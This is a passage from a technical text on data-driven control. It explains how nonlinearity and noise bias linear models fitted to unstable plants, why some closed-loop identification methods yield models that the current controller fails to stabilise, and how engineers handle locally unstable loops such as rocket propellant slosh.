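When a plant has two or more state variables, a saturated linear gain may stabilize it from fewer starting states than the actuator allows. *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control* uses an ordinary linear controller near the equilibrium and a minimum-time controller further out, to reach the largest possible region of attraction. The switching rule has some hysteresis, so that the controllers do not alternate rapidly at the border.

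### How large the experiment should be

The indirect method uses the derivatives of $f$ at the equilibrium, but least squares fits the slope that best matches the data, and the two differ over large movements. For a pendulum swinging between −69° and 69°, a line through the end points of the sine curve has a slope 22% below the sine's derivative at zero.

On the upright pendulum this is dangerous, because it makes gravity look weaker. A fit to such data gives a gravity coefficient of 0.76 instead of 0.98. An angle gain of −9, with suitable damping, stabilises this model, but the real pendulum needs a gain more negative than −9.8. With a gain of −9, the real pendulum would leave the upright position and come to rest leaning at about 41°, if the motor could hold it there.

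Keeping the experiment small reduces the error. De Persis and Tesi treat the remainder in the data as a small disturbance. In their notation, $D$ collects the remainders over the experiment and $X_1$ the states one step later. They find the smallest $\gamma$ with $DD^\top \preceq \gamma X_1X_1^\top$, which compares the remainder's energy with the signal's. Their design program returns a gain together with a number $\alpha$, and the gain provably stabilises the equilibrium if

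$$\gamma < \frac{\alpha^2}{4 + 2\alpha}.$$

With starting states and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the pendulum data gave $\gamma \approx 10^{-6}$, below the limit of about $4\times10^{-4}$. When the range was widened to between −0.5 and 0.5, the method still consistently returned stabilising gains, though the condition did not always hold. In that range the angle starts up to 28° from upright, where the linear approximation of the sine is only 4% off.

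Small inputs alone do not guarantee useful data. De Persis and Tesi (2021), in *Designing Experiments for Data-Driven Control of Nonlinear Systems*, give the counterexample $x(t+1) = x(t)^2 + u(t)$. If the state starts at 0.1 and the inputs are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.1221, the state equals the input at each step, so their effects cannot be separated from the data. The same inputs would be informative on the linearised plant. A similar sequence exists for every starting value, however small.

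Their remedy is to scale down the experiment by multiplying the starting state and every input by the same factor $\varepsilon$. The linear part of the response shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the remainder shrinks faster. In the counterexample, halving the inputs to 0.05, 0.055 and 0.061 already gives a second state of 0.0525, which differs from the second input. They prove that if the linearised plant is controllable and the original inputs are varied enough, any sufficiently small $\varepsilon$ leads to a stabilising gain.

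They tested this on the pendulum, which started upright and moved by about 28° under random torques between −5 and 5. For comparison, the same experiment on the linearised plant gave a gain of $[-56.9,\ -12.6]$.

| Scale $\varepsilon$ | Largest angle, roughly | Difference from the linear plant's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28° | 0.0082 |
| 0.5 | 14° | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 3° | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.3° | 0.00001 |

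Every gain in the table stabilised the pendulum. Even the largest experiment gave almost the same gain as the linear plant, so scaling down helped little in this example. Halving the amplitude of the experiment reduced the difference between the two gains by a factor of four, as expected from a cubic remainder, which falls by that factor relative to the signal.

These data contained no noise, and De Persis and Tesi warn that scaling down may make real data more sensitive to it. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the pendulum moves by about 0.005 radians, so a sensor error of 0.001 radians is a fifth of the signal. In their earlier tests on the chemical reactor model, with signals of size around 1, the method consistently returned stabilising gains with noise of about 0.01, and did so in more than half of the cases with noise of about 0.1. The theoretical guarantee held only with noise of about 0.0001.

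### Trading noise against nonlinearity

Xin, She and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data*, analyse both errors together. Each of their $N$ experiments lasts one step. It sets one state or input to $+q$ or $-q$ and the others to zero, and least squares then fits $A$ and $B$ to all the results. If the remainder is at most $\beta$ times the square of the amplitude, the error bound has the form

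$$\frac{C_1\,\sigma}{q\sqrt N} + C_2\,\beta\,q ,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the number of states and inputs, and on the confidence level. The first term comes from noise and falls with a larger amplitude, while the second comes from nonlinearity and rises. The best amplitude shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$, and so does the error. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many experiments, compared with four times on a linear plant.

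That rate is a worst case. The $+q$ and $-q$ experiments cancel any quadratic remainder exactly, and a cubic remainder, like the pendulum's, leaves a bias that scales as $q^2$. The smallest achievable error then falls as $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many experiments.

Xin and colleagues simulated a hanging pendulum with strong noise, of standard deviation 0.5 in each state. For the gravity coefficient, whose true size is 0.98, the two errors work out as follows:

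| Amplitude $q$ | Bias from nonlinearity | Noise error, 12 experiments | Noise error, 300 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (69°) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 (52°) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 (34°) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The smallest amplitude gives the worst estimate with 12 experiments but the best with 300. Simulations of the full matrices show the same reversal.

They also fitted a model to one long recording with random inputs. Its error levelled off near 1, roughly the size of the coefficients. Smaller inputs did not help, because the process noise alone drove the pendulum far from the equilibrium. This happened partly because the discretisation makes their simulated pendulum unstable even when hanging, with small swings growing by 4.8% per step. The one-step experiments avoid this drift. Setting a physical machine to an exact starting state can be difficult, but random errors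 of 0.1 in the starting states and inputs had a negligible effect in their tests.

Another way to keep the data small is to discard runs that grow too large. *Data-driven stabilization of continuous-time systems with noisy input-output data* (2026) records half-second runs of a pendulum on a cart and drops any run in which the angle exceeds 0.1 radians, about 6°. Its design used 25 of the remaining runs. Discarding runs is reasonable when the noise has a hard limit, as in that paper. With least squares it can introduce bias, because the remaining runs are those in which the noise happened to push the pendulum back.

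### Covering the remainder in the design

Some nonlinearity always remains in the data. Hu, De Persis and Tesi (2023), in *Learning controllers from data via kernel-based interpolation*, describe the common approach as two tasks: bound the remainder, then design a controller that tolerates it. (They apply this to nonlinear kernel models, but it works for linear models too.)

For a linear design, the engineer can add the remainder bound to the noise limit and use the set-based methods from the section on robust design. Guo and colleagues do this with ten samples from a pendulum that starts 0.01 radians from upright. They set the limit at twice the largest remainder in the experiment, which they could calculate because they had simulated the plant. On hardware, the limit has to come from physics or a cautious guess.

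As with any hard noise limit, a longer recording does not shrink the set of plausible models much. Using a smaller amplitude in the experiment does shrink it, until the noise dominates. The limit covers only the remainder during the experiment. The resulting gain stabilises the equilibrium, but how far the plant can move from that equilibrium in operation depends on the region of attraction.

Including the sine in the model removes the pendulum's remainder. *Event-triggered control of nonlinear systems from data* (2025) uses a controller that feeds back the angle, the velocity and the sine of the angle, and proves convergence from every starting state. The proof assumes unlimited torque, so the limits above still apply to a real motor.

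### Several operating points and a limited range

A plant that works over a wide range may need more than one linear model. The engineer chooses a few operating points, runs a small experiment around each and fits a separate $A$ and $B$. The engineer can then treat these models as the plausible plants in a robust design and look for a single gain, or use gain scheduling, which means computing a gain for each point and switching or interpolating between the gains.

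Scheduling can fail even if every gain stabilizes the plant at its own operating point. The two closed loops in the section on robust design both have spectral radius 0.5, but alternating between them at every step multiplies some states by about 4.5 every two steps. Changing operating points slowly enough avoids this, as does having a common Lyapunov function for all the loops.

Each operating point $(\bar x, \bar u)$ also needs its own constant input $\bar u$, so the policy becomes $u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x)$. An error in $\bar u$ acts like a constant disturbance. With the low-effort gain on the one-state plant, an error of 0.1 moves the resting point by 1.1, which may put it outside the range where the linear model holds.

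Finally, the engineer has to keep the plant within that range. Stein recommends limiting the operator's commands and checking that the worst expected disturbance cannot push the state out of the region of attraction. A sudden change of set point also counts as a disturbance, because it moves the equilibrium but not the state. If the certified region covers deviations of up to 22°, a 30° change should be made in smaller steps. The plant should settle after each step, and the engineer should check the region again at every intermediate point.

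## When the real system is stable but the linear model says it is not

A controller can also run well on the real machine even though the closed loop computed from the linear model has a spectral radius above 1. This mismatch causes no immediate failure, but an engineer who uses the model to evaluate or redesign the controller could replace it with one that makes the plant unstable.

If the plant is nonlinear, this mismatch has two possible explanations. The equilibrium may be stable and the fitted slope wrong, or the equilibrium may be unstable while the nonlinearity keeps the state bounded.

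### A stable equilibrium with the wrong slope

Suppose the closed loop is

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + 0.5\,x(t)^3 .$$

Small deviations shrink by about 10% per step, and the state returns to zero from any start within $|x| < 0.447$. An engineer who does not know this equation runs many one-step experiments from normally distributed starting states and fits a line through the origin. With enough data, the least-squares slope converges to

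$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(t)\,x(t+1)]}{\mathbb{E}[x(t)^2]} = 0.9 + 0.5\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = 0.9 + 1.5\,s^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the starting states. At $s = 0.3$ the slope is 1.035, so the fitted model is unstable. More experiments of the same kind only confirm the wrong value.

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. Here is the slope for three kinds of starting states, first with equal standard deviations and then with equal ranges (taking the range of the normal distribution as three standard deviations either side):

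| Starting states | Slope, standard deviation 0.3 | Slope, range ±0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.035 | 0.945 |
| Uniform | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Samples of a sine wave | 0.968 | 1.001 |

*Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (2018) shows the same effect with lines fitted to an arctangent curve. Normally distributed inputs gave the best fit near zero. A sine wave spends most of its time near its extremes, so it gave a better fit there and a worse one in the middle. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) states more generally that such a model is the best one only for the chosen input. For normally distributed inputs, the fitted line is the same as the describing function, according to *Structure Discrimination in Block-Oriented Models Using Linear Approximations* (2018).

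The linear model wrongly predicts that the equilibrium is unstable, but it correctly shows that the loop does not return to the equilibrium from some of the states in the data. The least-squares slope is an average of the ratios $x(t+1)/x(t)$, weighted by $x(t)^2$. In this loop the ratio is below 1 whenever $|x| < 0.447$, so without noise the average can exceed 1 only if some experiments started outside the region of attraction. About 14% of the normally distributed starting states were outside it.

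A long recording of the running loop rarely produces this error. The squared slope cannot exceed the ratio of $\sum x(t+1)^2$ to $\sum x(t)^2$, and in one continuous recording these sums differ only in their first and last terms. A slope of 1.035 would require the last squared state to be at least 7% of the whole sum. If a loop has run steadily for hours but looks unstable on the model, I would first check whether the model came from short experiments or from data recorded under a different controller.

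### An unstable equilibrium with a bounded state

Now reverse the signs:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) - 0.5\,x(t)^3 .$$

This is the locally unstable loop from the previous section with a weaker cubic term. A linear model with slope 1.1 is correct at zero, but the state settles at $\pm 0.447$ from almost any start within $|x| < 2.05$. The loop looks stable to an operator, with a small constant offset.

A line fitted to large movements of this loop has the opposite error. The two loops compare as follows, for normally distributed starting states:

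| Standard deviation of the states | Slope for $0.9x + 0.5x^3$ | Slope for $1.1x - 0.5x^3$ |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.900 | 1.100 |
| 0.15 | 0.934 | 1.066 |
| 0.3 | 1.035 | 0.965 |

At a standard deviation of 0.3, both lines give the wrong answer about stability at zero. Repeating the experiment at half the amplitude distinguishes the two cases, because the slope falls in one and rises in the other. If the remainder is cubic, the engineer can also extrapolate the slope to zero amplitude by taking four times the slope at half amplitude, subtracting the slope at full amplitude and dividing by three. For the first loop, this gives $(4 \times 0.934 - 1.035)/3 = 0.90$.

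Noise limits how well this works. With process noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 100 experiments at each amplitude, the standard error is 0.017 at full amplitude, 0.033 at half amplitude and 0.045 for the extrapolated slope. A single estimate of 1.035 is only two standard errors above 1, so it could come from a linear, stable loop.

A ridge penalty can hide the problem completely. Xin and colleagues include one in their fit, and their error bound has a separate term for the bias it causes. With 100 experiments at a standard deviation of 0.3, the sum of squared states is about 9, so a penalty of 1 multiplies the fitted slope by 0.9. This reduces a slope of 1.035 to 0.93, which is close to the true slope by accident. The same penalty would reduce the slope of a truly unstable linear loop from 1.1 to 0.99, making it look stable.

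If the plant rests at 0.447, the engineer should build the linear model around that point. With $x$ measured from there, the slope is 0.8, and the usual stability tests work again. A line through the origin, fitted to data at the resting point, has a slope of exactly 1 instead, because $x(t+1) = x(t)$ there.

### What fails in the design calculations

The mismatch usually shows up in simulations. With a slope of 1.035, a simulated state grows 31-fold in 100 steps, while the real one decays. The predicted long-run cost is infinite, so any comparison based on the model ranks the working controller last.

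Software may not report an infinite cost, however. Many programs find the cost by solving the Lyapunov equation $P = M + L^\top P L$ as a set of linear equations. These equations usually have a solution even when the infinite sum behind them diverges. With $L = 1.035$ and $M = 1$, the answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 - 1.035^2} = -14.0 .$$

The correct value for the linear loop with slope 0.9 is 5.3. An optimiser that minimises cost would prefer $-14$ to every stable controller.

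With several states, the error can be harder to spot. If $L$ has 0.99 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the solution for $M = I$ has diagonal entries 50.3 and −4.8. Its trace is 45.5, which looks like a reasonable cost even though the loop is unstable. The software should therefore check the spectral radius of $L$, or the smallest eigenvalue of $P$, before it uses the trace.

Policy iteration has a related problem. This method computes the cost matrix $P$ of the current gain, then finds the gain that minimises today's cost plus the future cost under $P$, and repeats. The proof that each round lowers the cost assumes that the first gain stabilises the model. Take the plant $x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.5x(t)^3 + u(t)$ with a gain of −0.2, which gives the first loop above. One-step experiments with a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent inputs give $\hat a = 1.235$ and $\hat b = 1$.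 With $Q = R = 1$, the solver returns $P = -14.6$ for the current gain. The function to minimise is then

$$u^2 - 14.6\,(1.235\,x + u)^2,$$

which has no minimum. Setting its gradient to zero finds the maximum instead.

The resulting gain of −1.33 stabilises both the model and the plant, but only by luck. If the fitted closed loop were 1.5 instead of 1.035, the same step would give a gain of +8.4 and a closed loop of 10.1 on the model. Iterating the Riccati equation from a positive definite $P$ avoids the problem because it needs no initial gain. Here it gives a gain of −0.83, which also stabilises the plant.

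But even a correct design calculation can produce a destabilizing gain if the model has certain errors. Suppose the plant is linear with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$, and the current gain is again −0.2. A poor model has $\hat a = 1.135$ and $\hat b = 0.5$, so it also predicts a closed-loop coefficient of 1.035. The minimum variance gain for this model is −2.27, which would bring the model to rest in one step. On the plant, this gain gives a closed-loop coefficient of −1.17, so it destabilizes a loop that was stable.

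Gevers, in *Towards a joint design of identification and control*, bounds the square root of the cost achieved on the plant by the square root of the cost on the model plus a term that measures how far apart the signals in the two closed loops are. Plants with $a = 0.99$ and $a = 1.01$ behave very differently without control, but under a gain of −0.5 their closed-loop coefficients are 0.49 and 0.51, so either could serve as a model of the other for control design. If the model's closed loop is unstable, its cost is infinite and the bound gives no information about the plant.

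### Identification methods that guarantee an unstable model

A linear model can wrongly predict instability even when the plant itself is linear. Codrons, Anderson and Gevers (2002), in *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller*, prove that some standard methods for identifying the plant always produce a model that the controller used during the experiment does not stabilise.

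The problem arises with controllers that have their own dynamics, such as an integrator, which sums past errors to remove a constant offset. Engineers describe such a controller and its plant by transfer functions, $C(z)$ and $G(z)$, which give the ratio of output to input for signals proportional to $z^t$. A pole is a value of $z$ where the ratio is infinite, and a zero is a value where it equals 0. A system with a pole outside the unit circle is unstable on its own. An integrator has a pole on the circle, at $z = 1$.

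The controller computes the input from the measured output $y$:

$$u = C\,(r_1 - y) + r_2 .$$

The engineer can excite the loop by changing the set point $r_1$ or by adding a signal $r_2$ to the plant's input. The loop is properly stable only if all four responses, from each of $r_1$ and $r_2$ to each of $y$ and $u$, are stable.

The indirect method fits one of these responses and then calculates the plant from it, using the known controller. For example, the response from $r_2$ to $y$ is

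$$H = \frac{G}{1+GC}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat G = \frac{\hat H}{1 - C\hat H}.$$

Suppose $C$ contains an integrator. On the real plant, a constant $r_2$ has no lasting effect on $y$, because the integrator builds up an input that cancels it. So $H$ is exactly zero at $z = 1$. An estimate from noisy data is never exactly zero there. Suppose the estimate gives a steady output of 0.01 when $r_2 = 1$. In the loop formed by $\hat G$ and $C$, the integrator then adds this 0.01 at every step, and the input grows without bound. More data makes the steady output smaller but never removes it.

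In algebraic terms, the true response has a zero that cancels the controller's unstable pole, and the estimated zero misses it slightly. Zeros of the controller outside or on the unit circle cause the same trouble when the calculation divides by $C$. Codrons and colleagues work through three classical approaches:

| Method | Fitted responses | Controller has an unstable pole | Controller has an unstable zero |
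|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | $r_1$ to $y$ | always unstable | always unstable |
| Indirect | $r_2$ to $y$ | always unstable | always stable |
| Indirect | $r_1$ to $u$ | always stable | always unstable |
| Indirect | $r_2$ to $u$ | always unstable | always unstable |
| Coprime-factor | $r_1$ to $y$ and to $u$ | check | always unstable |
| Coprime-factor | $r_2$ to $y$ and to $u$ | always unstable | check |
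| Direct | none; fits $G$ to $u$ and $y$ | check | check |

The entries describe the loop formed by the model and the current controller, assuming the fitted responses are stable. The coprime-factor method divides the response of $y$ to an excitation by the response of $u$ to the same excitation. For the indirect method, "unstable" includes poles and zeros on the unit circle, but for the coprime-factor method those only need to be checked. If a controller has both kinds of singularity, the worse entry applies.

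### The ν-gap and the stability margin

To judge whether a model is good enough for a redesign, Codrons and colleagues use a distance between plants called the ν-gap (nu-gap), which Vinnicombe introduced in 1993. For plants with one input and one output it is

$$\delta_\nu(G_1, G_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|G_1 - G_2|}{\sqrt{1+|G_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|G_2|^2}},$$

with both transfer functions evaluated at $z = e^{j\omega}$. The formula applies only if the plants satisfy a condition on their unstable poles and on how their frequency responses wind around the origin. Otherwise the ν-gap is 1, its largest value.

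This distance suits feedback design better than the plain difference. At a frequency where two plants amplify the input 100 and 200 times, the difference is 100, but the fraction above is only 0.005. The fraction is small because strong amplification makes feedback effective, and the exact amount hardly matters. Gains of 1 and −1 differ by only 2, but the fraction is 1, because a controller that corrects one plant's errors tends to enlarge the other's.

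The matching measure for a controller is the generalised stability margin, $b_{G,C}$. Collect the four responses of the loop in a matrix $T$ and let $\|T\|_\infty$ be its largest spectral norm over all frequencies. Then

$$b_{G,C} = \frac{1}{\|T\|_\infty}$$

if the loop is stable, and zero if it is not. The test is simple: if a new controller $\bar C$ stabilises the model $\hat G$ and

$$b_{\hat G,\bar C} > \delta_\nu(G, \hat G),$$

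it also stabilises the plant $G$. The test is exact for a whole set of plants, in the sense that a controller stabilises every plant within a given ν-gap of the model only if its margin exceeds that gap.

A model that the current controller fails to stabilise must therefore be at least $b_{G,C}$ away from the plant. This makes the mismatch more serious when the current controller is cautious, because a cautious controller has a large margin on the plant. The new controller then needs an even larger margin on the model, and such a controller may not exist.

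Sometimes a different controller has a large enough margin on the model to guarantee that it stabilises the plant. In the policy iteration example, the linearised plant has $a = 1.1$, the model has $\hat a = 1.235$, and the ν-gap between them is 0.13. The current gain of −0.2 has a margin of 0.10 on the plant and zero on the model. A gain of −0.7 has a margin of 0.37 on the model, which exceeds the ν-gap, so it is guaranteed to stabilise the plant near zero. An engineer can't compute the ν-gap to an unknown plant and has to use an upper bound from the data instead.

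### The flexible transmission

Codrons and colleagues tested the methods in simulation on a flexible transmission, a benchmark plant with two resonances. The controller in use had an integrator and a pair of zeros outside the unit circle, at $1.26 \pm 0.20j$. It stabilised the plant with a margin of 0.276, and the largest margin any controller could reach was 0.462.

Each experiment had 1,000 samples, with excitation of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.05. Every model structure contained the true plant, so noise alone caused the errors. The researchers then used each model to design a faster controller, aiming for no constant error and an overshoot below 10%.

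| Method and excitation | Current controller's margin on the model | ν-gap to the plant | Largest possible margin on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, $r_2$ to $y$ | 0 (unstable) | 1 | 0.239 |
| Coprime-factor, $r_1$ | 0 (unstable) | 1 | 0.030 |
| Coprime-factor, $r_2$ | 0.252 | 0.188 | 0.456 |
| Direct, $r_1$ | 0.275 | 0.062 | 0.476 |

In the indirect experiment, the zero that should have been at 1 came out at 0.959. The resulting model also had a false zero at 1, which blocks constant inputs, so the new controller needed two integrators to remove a constant error. The controller was stable and performed well on the model but was unstable on the plant. The other three indirect variants gave similar results.

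The coprime-factor model from $r_1$ led to the same outcome, except that the response on the model was also poor. The same method produced a suitable model from $r_2$ with the same number of samples. The direct method gave the most accurate model in the table, although it has no theoretical guarantee.

### Changing the excitation or the method

The easiest remedy is to choose the excitation to suit the controller. If the controller has an integrator but no zeros on or outside the unit circle, the engineer should excite the set point and fit the response from $r_1$ to $u$. If it has such zeros but no unstable poles, the engineer should excite the plant's input and fit the response from $r_2$ to $y$. No indirect method works for a controller with both, like the one on the flexible transmission.

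Codrons and colleagues mention a fix by Goodwin and Welsh, who force the estimated response to equal the true value at each of the controller's troublesome poles and zeros. This restores the cancellation that noise destroys, but the engineer has to know those true values.

The direct method avoids the problem by ignoring the controller, but noisy feedback biases its result, as described earlier, unless the noise model is right. The stability of the result also needs checking. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a stricter check, again on a flexible transmission. The engineer identifies the whole running loop as a single system and compares its poles with the poles calculated from the model and the controller. A model fitted to closed-loop data reproduced the real loop's step response better than one fitted to open-loop data, and a redesign based on it can improve performance significantly.

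### Searching only among models that the controller stabilises

A more systematic remedy, shown here for the one-state plant, is to fit the closed loop and require it to be stable. Under $u = K_0x + \eta$, the loop is $x(t+1) = c\,x(t) + b\,\eta(t)$. The engineer can fit $c$ and $b$ subject to $|\hat c| < 1$ and then compute $\hat a = \hat c - \hat bK_0$. $K_0$ stabilises this model whatever the data, because $\hat a + \hat bK_0 = \hat c$.

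The dual Youla parameterisation, which Hansen, Franklin and Kosut proposed for identification in 1989, extends this to linear plants and controllers of any order:

1. Choose any auxiliary plant $N/M$ that the controller $C = U/V$ stabilises, where $N$, $M$, $U$ and $V$ are stable transfer functions with $VM + UN = 1$.
2. Filter the recorded signals to get $\bar r = Ur_1 + Vr_2$ and $\bar z = My - Nu$.
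3. Fit a stable transfer function $\hat R$ that predicts $\bar z$ from $\bar r$.
4. Compute the model $\hat G = (N + V\hat R)/(M - U\hat R)$.

The closed loop has the denominator $V(M - U\hat R) + U(N + V\hat R)$. The terms in $\hat R$ cancel, leaving $VM + UN = 1$, so the loop is stable for every stable $\hat R$. Every linear plant that the controller stabilises has this form, so the restriction excludes no correct model. Step 3 is also an ordinary open-loop fit, because $\bar r$ does not depend on the noise.

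Codrons and colleagues used a model of the unloaded flexible transmission as the auxiliary plant, while the real transmission carried half its load. The method returned a model with 28 states, which they reduced to four. The current controller had a margin of 0.280 on the reduced model, close to the true 0.276, but the ν-gap to the plant was 0.512, eight times that of the direct method. The faster controller they designed had a margin of only 0.074 on the model, far too small to pass the test. It still stabilised the plant, with a margin of 0.056.

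So the guarantee covers the old controller but offers little assurance about a new one. It also does not make the model accurate. In the first cubic example, an unrestricted fit gives a slope of 1.035, and restricting the slope to at most 0.999 gives 0.999. The predicted cost is then 500 instead of 5.3, which is positive but still too inaccurate to be useful.

Sugie and Maruta (2020) also list practical drawbacks in *On simplification of Dual-Youla approach for closed-loop identification*. The models tend to have too many states, few engineers in industry know how to compute the factors, and prior knowledge about the plant is hard to use. Their alternative fits the plant's own parameters. It simulates each candidate model with the recorded input plus a correction, which the controller computes from the difference between the measured and simulated outputs. If the controller stabilises the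 candidate, the simulation stays bounded even when the plant is unstable.

They tested this on a simulated steel ball held up by an electromagnet, using 100 noisy data sets. The estimates of its four parameters showed no significant bias, even when the correction came from a different controller than the one that held the ball. Fixing the coil's resistance and inductance and the ball's mass at their measured values left two unknowns and reduced the spread of the estimates. However, the method does not guarantee that the controller stabilises the final model, although candidate models that it does not stabilise tend to fit badly.

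### Internal Controller Identification

Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, extended the dual Youla idea to nonlinear plants and controllers. Their method, Internal Controller Identification, builds the model from two parts, a trainable stable system $S$ and a copy of the controller. For the control law $u = K(y) + r$, the model's output is

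$$\hat y = S\big(\hat u - K(\hat y)\big).$$

When the real controller closes the loop around this model, its contribution to the input cancels that of the copy, apart from noise. This leaves $S$ driven by the excitation $r$, and $S$ is stable by construction. The model can still be unstable on its own, and it must be if the plant is unstable.

For $S$, the method uses neural networks whose structure keeps them stable for all parameter values, so ordinary gradient descent can train them. In the indirect version, the network learns to predict $y$ from $r$. This gives a consistent estimate for linear systems, whatever the noise spectrum. For nonlinear systems, a bias remains, which is proportional to the square of the noise when the noise is small.

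The guarantee requires a controller that is stable itself and whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This rules out an integrator. In the linear case, the formula for the model is the indirect method with the response from $r_2$ to $y$. Codrons and colleagues proved that this version of the indirect method is safe for stable controllers and unsafe for all others. The method in this form therefore could not have fixed the flexible transmission.

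In the 2025 experiment, the plant was $x(t+1) = x(t)^2 + 1 + u(t)$ and the controller cancelled the square. Like the plant, the learned model diverged without control and was stable with it. Its mean squared error in closed loop was 0.0034. However, a quadratic controller does not meet the theorem's condition, because its output changes faster and faster as $y$ grows.

*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, the 2026 extension, uses a controller that does meet it. The plant is

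$$x(t+1) = 3x(t) + \tanh x(t) + u(t),$$

which grows fourfold per step near zero, and the controller $-3.5y + 0.3\tanh y$ reduces this factor to 0.8. The researchers trained each method 40 times on 40 trajectories of 100 steps and then ran every model under the controller.

| Method | Reproduces the unstable plant | Models that the controller failed to stabilise |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Controller Identification, indirect | yes | 0 of 40 |
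| Internal Controller Identification, direct | no | 0 of 40 |
| Ordinary network, simulated in closed loop | yes | 1 of 40 |
| Ordinary network, direct | no | 10 of 40 |

The direct version of the method feeds the recorded input to the model. Its models were all stable under the controller, as the theorem guarantees, but they were also stable without it, which is badly wrong for this plant. An ordinary network trained in a simulated loop with the controller did almost as well as the indirect version, but it needed safeguards such as gradient clipping to keep training from diverging.

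A second test, on a simulated robot that is stable without control, shows why a good match under the current controller is not enough for a redesign. A score of 100% means a perfect prediction, and 0% means the prediction is no better than a constant equal to the average output. With weak excitation and no noise, the direct version scored 95% in closed loop but −28% without the controller, while the indirect version scored 97% and 64%. With strong, slowly varying measurement noise, the direct version scored slightly higher in closed loop (88% against 83%) but much lower without the controller (−7% against 61%). A new controller changes the input, so the scores without the controller are the better guide for a redesign.

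Even models with a stability guarantee can perform poorly when trained on little data. An ordinary fit to four noisy trajectories scored 68%, while a model pretrained on a robot with less drag scored 87% without adaptation. Keeping the new fit close to the pretrained model prevented this drop in score. Friction that varied from place to place also caused errors. On unfamiliar terrain, models without terrain information scored 42%, compared with 87% for models given a friction map.

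None of these methods suits a loop like $1.1x - 0.5x^3$, whose equilibrium at zero is unstable. A brief disturbance moves the state away from zero permanently, so the loop is not stable in the sense that the dual Youla method requires. Constraining the model to be stable when fitting it to data from around zero would hide this real instability.

### Living with a locally unstable loop

Without noise, the loop $1.1x - 0.5x^3$ settles about 0.45 from zero, a squared deviation of 0.2. With a state cost of 1 and no input cost, its average cost is therefore 0.2 per step, although the linear model at zero predicts an infinite cost. If the offset does no harm, it may be better to leave such a loop alone than to risk a new controller.

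Rocket engineers face this choice with liquid propellant, which can make up more than 90% of a launch vehicle's mass. The propellant sloshes in the tanks, and the control system can amplify the sloshing when it steers the engines. Damping grows with the size of the waves, so a loop that is unstable for small waves can settle into a steady oscillation, called a limit cycle, in which the damping balances the amplification.

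Ottander, Hall and Powers, in *Practical Methodology for the Inclusion of Nonlinear Slosh Damping*, calculate the size of this oscillation. If the damping force is proportional to the square of the velocity, the best linear damping coefficient for a sine-shaped motion is proportional to its amplitude. In their example of a large upper stage, the loop is unstable at 1% damping and meets the required combined gain and phase margin at 4.8%. They proceed in three steps:

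1. Find the damping at which the loop just meets the required margin, and the wave height that produces this damping.
2. Assume that unmodelled errors use up the whole margin, so that the liquid keeps oscillating at this height.
3. Calculate how far the engines would swing, and accept the design if the steering system can sustain that motion.

This is more cautious than predicting the limit cycle from the model alone, because the second step allows for model error. The oscillation still has to be small. On the second flight of SpaceX's Falcon 1 in 2007, a large limit cycle involving the liquid oxygen tank developed about 90 seconds into the second-stage burn and led to an early engine shutdown. SpaceX then added baffles to the tank to increase damping.

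Other rockets have flown safely with such instabilities. NASA's *Flying Through Periods of Instability* reports that the Atlas II did so with slosh modes that were unstable in the linear analysis. The agency recommends comparing the time an oscillation takes to double with the time the vehicle spends in the unstable condition. For example, an oscillation that doubles every 20 seconds grows by a factor of 2.8 in 30 seconds, which may be acceptable if it starts small. Detailed nonlinear simulations should then confirm the result, with deliberate disturbances and with extra gain or delay in the loop.

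The precedents are weaker for crewed vehicles. NASA's *Treatment of Slosh Stability Margin Reductions for Human-Rated Launch Vehicles* (2022) found no conclusive evidence that engineers had allowed negative slosh margins, even briefly, on any crewed Saturn or Space Shuttle flight. It also warns against treating a lack of oscillations in flight as proof that the loop is robust, because a slow instability may never become visible if nothing excites it.

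The same caution applies to any bounded loop, because the bound depends on the plant's parameters. If the growth factor in the cubic example is 1.2 instead of 1.1, the resting point moves from 0.45 to 0.63, and halving the cubic coefficient has the same effect. Before accepting such a loop, the engineer should calculate the bound for the worst plausible parameters and disturbances, and check that the actuator can tolerate the motion for as long as it lasts. The engineer must also have measured the nonlinear term at that amplitude.

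## Designing from nonlinear learned models

An engineer who has measured a plant's nonlinear term can put it in the model. In the previous section, a line fitted to data from the loop $0.9x + 0.5x^3$ had a slope of 1.035 and wrongly predicted instability. Fitting $x$ and $x^3$ together to the same data gives the correct slope of 0.9 on average. With 100 experiments, the extra coefficient raises the slope's standard error from 0.017 to 0.026, but this increase is much smaller than the bias of 0.135 that the coefficient removes.

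This works because $x^3$ is the right function to add. When engineers don't know the right functions, they use more flexible models. A neural network has many weights, which training adjusts until the network's predictions match the data. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random but smooth, and gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every state. A latent model uses a learned function, called an encoder, to compress an image or a state with many variables into a few numbers, and then predicts how those numbers evolve.

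The error of a linear model of a linear plant is the same pair of matrices in every state, but the error of a flexible model varies from state to state and is usually largest where there are no data. An optimiser may steer the plant to those states because a wrong prediction there can make a bad action look good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation.

### Errors over many steps

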